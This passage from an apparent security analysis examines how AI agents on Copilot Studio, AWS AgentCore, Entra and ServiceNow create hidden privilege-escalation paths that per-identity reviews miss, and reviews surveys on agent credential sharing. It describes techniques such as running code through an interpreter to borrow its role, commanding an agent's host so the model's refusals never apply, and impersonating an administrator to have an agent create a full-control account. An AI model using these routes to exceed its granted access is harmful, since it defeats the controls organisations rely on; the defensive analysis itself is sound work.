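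Makers also have trouble seeing who uses their agents. Zenity Labs found no view in Copilot Studio that lists the agents connected to a given agent, and the borrowed agent's activity page shows no calls from other agents. Zenity Labs did see the call in the log of the agent that made it, so Underhill (2025) slightly overstates the problem in *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* by writing that such use bypasses audit controls. Finding missing edges from logs would therefore require the logs of every agent, not only those with sensitive access.

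Neither Zenity Labs nor Underhill reports a reply from Microsoft, and the feature is not among the ten misconfigurations Microsoft lists. Zenity sells a product that shows these connections. Shamir does not mention links from one Copilot Studio agent to another when describing the BloodHound extension, so the extension would probably miss this path.

### Permission to run code under another role

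Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents. It includes code interpreters, which are isolated environments where an agent can run code it has written. A company can create its own interpreter and give it a role, for example so that the code can read files in the company's storage.

Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* showed that people and programs can also invoke a code interpreter without going through an agent. The caller chooses the code, which runs with the interpreter's role. Suppose a developer cannot read a storage area with customer records but has permission to invoke code interpreters. One interpreter's role can read the records because a reporting agent needs them. A review of the developer would show permission to run code in an isolated environment, and a review of the role would show read access with a good justification. Together, these two permissions let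 the developer read the records.

This edge grants more authority than Ana's right to invoke Mara's agent does, because anyone who invokes a code interpreter writes the program it runs. T(a) therefore hardly limits that person, who gains P(role). The one partial restriction Sonrai Security found is the "Sandbox" network setting, which keeps an interpreter from reaching many AWS services but still allows several storage operations.

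BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* later reported that code inside an interpreter can read the role's temporary credentials, so it is safer to count everything the role permits, whatever the network setting. An interpreter without a role has no such credentials to read.

BeyondTrust found the same pattern in three other types of AgentCore resource, including the environment that runs the agents themselves. For that environment, AWS has two permissions that a reviewer could easily confuse:

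- One lets a person send a request to the agent, which answers with the tools its developer gave it.
- The other lets a person run commands on the virtual machine that hosts the agent. The model never receives the request, so its refusals and other safeguards have no effect.

The first permission is an ordinary "may invoke" edge, while the second gives the person the agent's whole role. A standard AWS policy for full access to AgentCore includes both. AWS advises customers to give the command permission only to those who need it.

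Customers also had few ways to see or restrict who used an interpreter. For many sensitive resources, AWS lets the owner attach a policy that lists who may use them. When Sonrai Security published its article, AgentCore had no such policies, so a reviewer had to check the permissions of every identity to find out who could invoke one interpreter. Administrators can block everyone except approved roles, but only with a rule set for the whole organisation. Sonrai Security, which sells tools for restricting cloud permissions, does not report a reply from AWS.

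AWS logs the creation of an interpreter by default but not its use. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* also warns customers about this gap. Unless a company has turned on the extra logging, its records would not show whether the developer had read the customer data.

The missing edge would be easy to add to existing tools. SpecterOps already has an edge for people who can replace a Lambda function's code, an ability that gives them much the same authority. However, the company's AWS extension for BloodHound Enterprise did not cover Bedrock at launch.

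### Roles that give one agent access to all the others

The problem with code interpreters gets worse if every agent can invoke every interpreter. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that AWS's starter toolkit creates roles that allow this. The toolkit is a command-line program that sets up a new agent on AgentCore and can create the agent's role automatically.

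The automatic roles covered all resources of a given type in the AWS account, not only those belonging to the new agent. An agent with such a role could read the other agents' stored conversations, invoke every code interpreter and run any other agent. It could also download any agent's stored program image, as well as images unrelated to agents.

In this case, a careful per-identity review could find most of the problem, because the role's policy has an asterisk where it should name a particular resource. A reviewer who asked whether a scheduling agent needed to read every other agent's conversations would presumably conclude that it didn't.

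A review of an agent's automatic role alone would not show what the agent could do through the interpreters, because each interpreter's permissions are listed in its own role. If one interpreter can read payroll, every agent with an automatic role can read payroll through it.

The permissions also become more dangerous in combination. An agent needs the right identifier to read another agent's stored conversations. Unit 42 found that identifier in a program image that the same role allowed the agent to download, so the requirement protects less than a reviewer might assume. A graph would need a rule for this combination, and whoever wrote the rule would have to know that images can contain these identifiers.

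The automatic roles would also make the graph dense. If a company sets up 20 agents this way, each can run the other 19, so a program should merge them into one node, as with other loops of agents.

Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS in November 2025. AWS responded that customers should "never" use the automatic roles in production, and it added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing. Unit 42 does not mention any change to the roles themselves. AWS's page about the toolkit lists "Instant Setup" as a benefit of creating roles automatically. A developer could easily keep the same role when a test agent becomes permanent.

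SpecterOps' extension does not cover Bedrock, which also affects this case because a path needs nodes for the agents and interpreters that the roles cover.

### An administrator role with more reach than its description

The Agent ID Administrator role in Microsoft's Entra directory is for managing agent identities and their blueprints. According to Microsoft's documentation, it applied only to objects related to agents. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026) showed that somebody with this role could also make themselves the owner of an ordinary application's service principal, add credentials to it, and sign in as the application. In Silverfort's demonstration, a test user with only this role took over an application with Global Administrator rights, which give control of the whole directory.

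Silverfort believes this happened because agent identities are a type of service principal. A permission to change the owners of agent identities appears to have applied to other service principals as well.

Reviewing each identity separately would have shown a person who manages agents and an application that needs powerful rights. Whoever reviewed the person might not have looked closely, because Entra's interface did not mark the person's role as privileged, although the documentation did.

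Finding this path required testing what the role could actually do, as well as combining the facts. An analyst who followed the documentation would have drawn edges from the role to agent identities and blueprints, but none to other applications. The edge to other applications was the only one missing, because BloodHound can represent ownership of a service principal and what that service principal can do.

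Silverfort reported the problem to Microsoft on 1 March 2026, Microsoft confirmed it on 26 March, and the fix had reached all customers by 9 April. An analyst who added the missing edge to the graph in March would have had to remove it in April because the path no longer existed. The role still controls agent identities, as intended, so the graph should keep the edges that represent that control.

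Silverfort, which sells identity security, also looked at how many of its customers could be affected. About 99% had at least one privileged service principal. Slightly more than half used agent identities, and almost half of that group had more than 100 of them. Few customers had assigned the Agent ID Administrator role to anyone, so the people who could have reached those service principals this way were rare.

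### When a software flaw creates the link

The ServiceNow case also depended on something other than assigned permissions. Companies that use ServiceNow for IT requests can connect its agents to outside chat programs. AppOmni, which sells security for business software, found that an outsider with no account could make ServiceNow treat them as any user whose email address they knew.

ServiceNow gave every customer the same secret for connecting outside programs to its agents. Its software then matched an outsider to a ServiceNow account by email address, without asking for a password or second factor. These two design choices let an outsider impersonate an administrator and start an agent with the administrator's permissions. In AppOmni's demonstration, the agent created a new account with full control of the customer's system.

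Per-identity reviews would have found an administrator who needed that role and an agent that administrators could use, but no entry for the outsider. A permission graph would have had no edge from the outsider to the administrator either, because nobody had granted any such permission. Even a node for anonymous callers would have appeared to have no access.

The agent also acted with the permissions of the user it was supposedly serving. This on-behalf-of access would have protected payroll from the clerk, but it offers no protection if the system misidentifies the user.

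The agent's tool asked for confirmation before making changes, but the outsider could give that too, as the impersonated user.

AppOmni also found that an active ServiceNow agent could run without being deployed anywhere, provided the caller had the necessary permissions. People familiar with ServiceNow had generally assumed that, outside testing, users could run an agent only if somebody had deployed it to a chat channel. An analyst who included only deployed agents in the graph would have left out some that users could run.

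AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the shared secrets and removing the powerful agent used in the demonstration. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. In the entry, ServiceNow says it updated its hosted systems in October 2025 and provided updates to customers who run the software themselves. An assessment added in January 2026 listed no known exploitation.

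Once a flaw like this is public, an analyst can add a temporary edge to the graph from anonymous callers to every user account on unpatched systems. Here the result would be obvious, since impersonating an administrator gives access to everything. For a flaw that exposes only some accounts, the graph could show which agents and data those accounts can reach.

### What surveys say about shared and excessive access

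The cases do not show how common these configurations are. Several surveys have covered agents' credentials and access, but their results depend heavily on the questions asked.

The frequently repeated figure that 69% of enterprises have agents that share credentials comes from a survey on agent security and identity by the technology news outlet VentureBeat. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that the survey took place in June 2026 and had 107 respondents, who could choose more than one description of how their organisation managed agents' identities. 48% said that some agents had their own identities but many still shared credentials, and 32% said that agents mostly ran on shared keys or on accounts borrowed from people or services. The 69%, or 74 respondents, are those whose answers indicated any credential sharing.

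A company with a few shared credentials therefore counts the same in this figure as one where every agent uses them. The sample is also small, so the margin of error would be about nine percentage points in either direction even if VentureBeat had chosen the respondents at random. VentureBeat's *Agentic security* reports on another survey, which put credential sharing at nearly two thirds.

SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* describes a differently worded survey that produced a very different number. In it, 54.5% of organisations said they required and enforced a unique identity for each agent. Another 32.2% had the requirement but didn't enforce it consistently, and only 3% acknowledged that agents still shared or inherited credentials. The last two groups total 35.2%, which is still about half of VentureBeat's figure. Respondents may answer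 more favourably when asked about policy than when asked what their agents use.

The same survey found that only 34.2% of organisations checked an agent's authorisation when it tried to act. The others relied on periodic reviews or on permissions they had set once. This suggests that many organisations depend on the kind of review that would miss the payroll case.

Other surveys asked about excessive access or visibility:

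- The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). Security Point Break (2026) reports that nearly three quarters said agents often get more access than they need, and 79% said agents create access paths that are hard to monitor.
- In a survey of 235 security leaders at large enterprises by Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, 71% had AI tools with access to core business systems, but only 16% governed that access effectively, according to Dataconomy. Saviynt sells software for managing identities and access.
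- Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* surveyed more than 300 security executives. Fewer than half could say with confidence where their agents were, what they could access or what they were authorised to do. Okta also sells identity software.
- Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human approval, while 49% can audit everything their agents do.

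These answers are opinions about respondents' own organisations, and nobody checked them against the agents' settings. A respondent who says agents "often" get too much access might be thinking of two agents or 200.

The questions also concern what agents can access, but effective authority depends equally on who can use the agents. An agent with too much access adds nothing to its only user's authority if that user already has the same access, while an agent with exactly the access it needs can add a great deal if the whole company may use it. Ten agents that share one account may cause no escalation if all their users could already see the same data. Measuring escalation would require asking how many people can do something through an agent that they cannot do themselves, and few respondents could answer that without first analysing the permissions.

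### Comparing the cases with per-identity reviews

No published study appears to have used both graph analysis and per-identity reviews on the same organisation's agents, so the case reports show what reviews can miss but not how often. The reports are also a biased sample, because researchers would have little reason to write about an agent whose excessive permissions an ordinary review had caught.

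The comparison also depends on how thorough the reviewer is. The table assumes that a reviewer sees one identity's assigned permissions and knows what the vendor's documentation says about them. A reviewer who also checks each agent's settings would notice that the first two cases use maker credentials. In the last column, "partly" means that the tool has some of the edges on the path but lacks at least one, or that its coverage is uncertain.

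| Case | What reviews of each identity would show | What combining the facts adds | Whether BloodHound has the edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio agent with maker credentials | The maker's access, which looks justified; no entry for anonymous callers | Everyone who can use the agent can reach the maker's data through its tools | Mostly, if the credential setting is confirmed; unclear for anonymous callers |
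| Connected Agents | A person who may build agents, and a support agent that needs its mailbox | The person can send email from that mailbox through a second agent | Partly; links between Copilot Studio agents appear to be missing |
| AgentCore code interpreter | Permission to run code, and a role that needs its access | Whoever can invoke the interpreter gains its role | No, at the launch of the AWS extension |
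| AgentCore starter toolkit | A role that covers every agent and interpreter in the account, which should already cause concern | What the agent can reach through the interpreters' own roles | Partly; the roles but not the Bedrock resources, at launch |
| Agent ID Administrator, before the fix | A role that covers only agents, according to its documentation | Nothing, unless somebody has tested the role's real scope | Partly; ownership and its consequences, but not the undocumented link |
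| ServiceNow account linking, before the fix | A legitimate administrator, and an agent that administrators may use | Nothing, because the link came from a software flaw | No |
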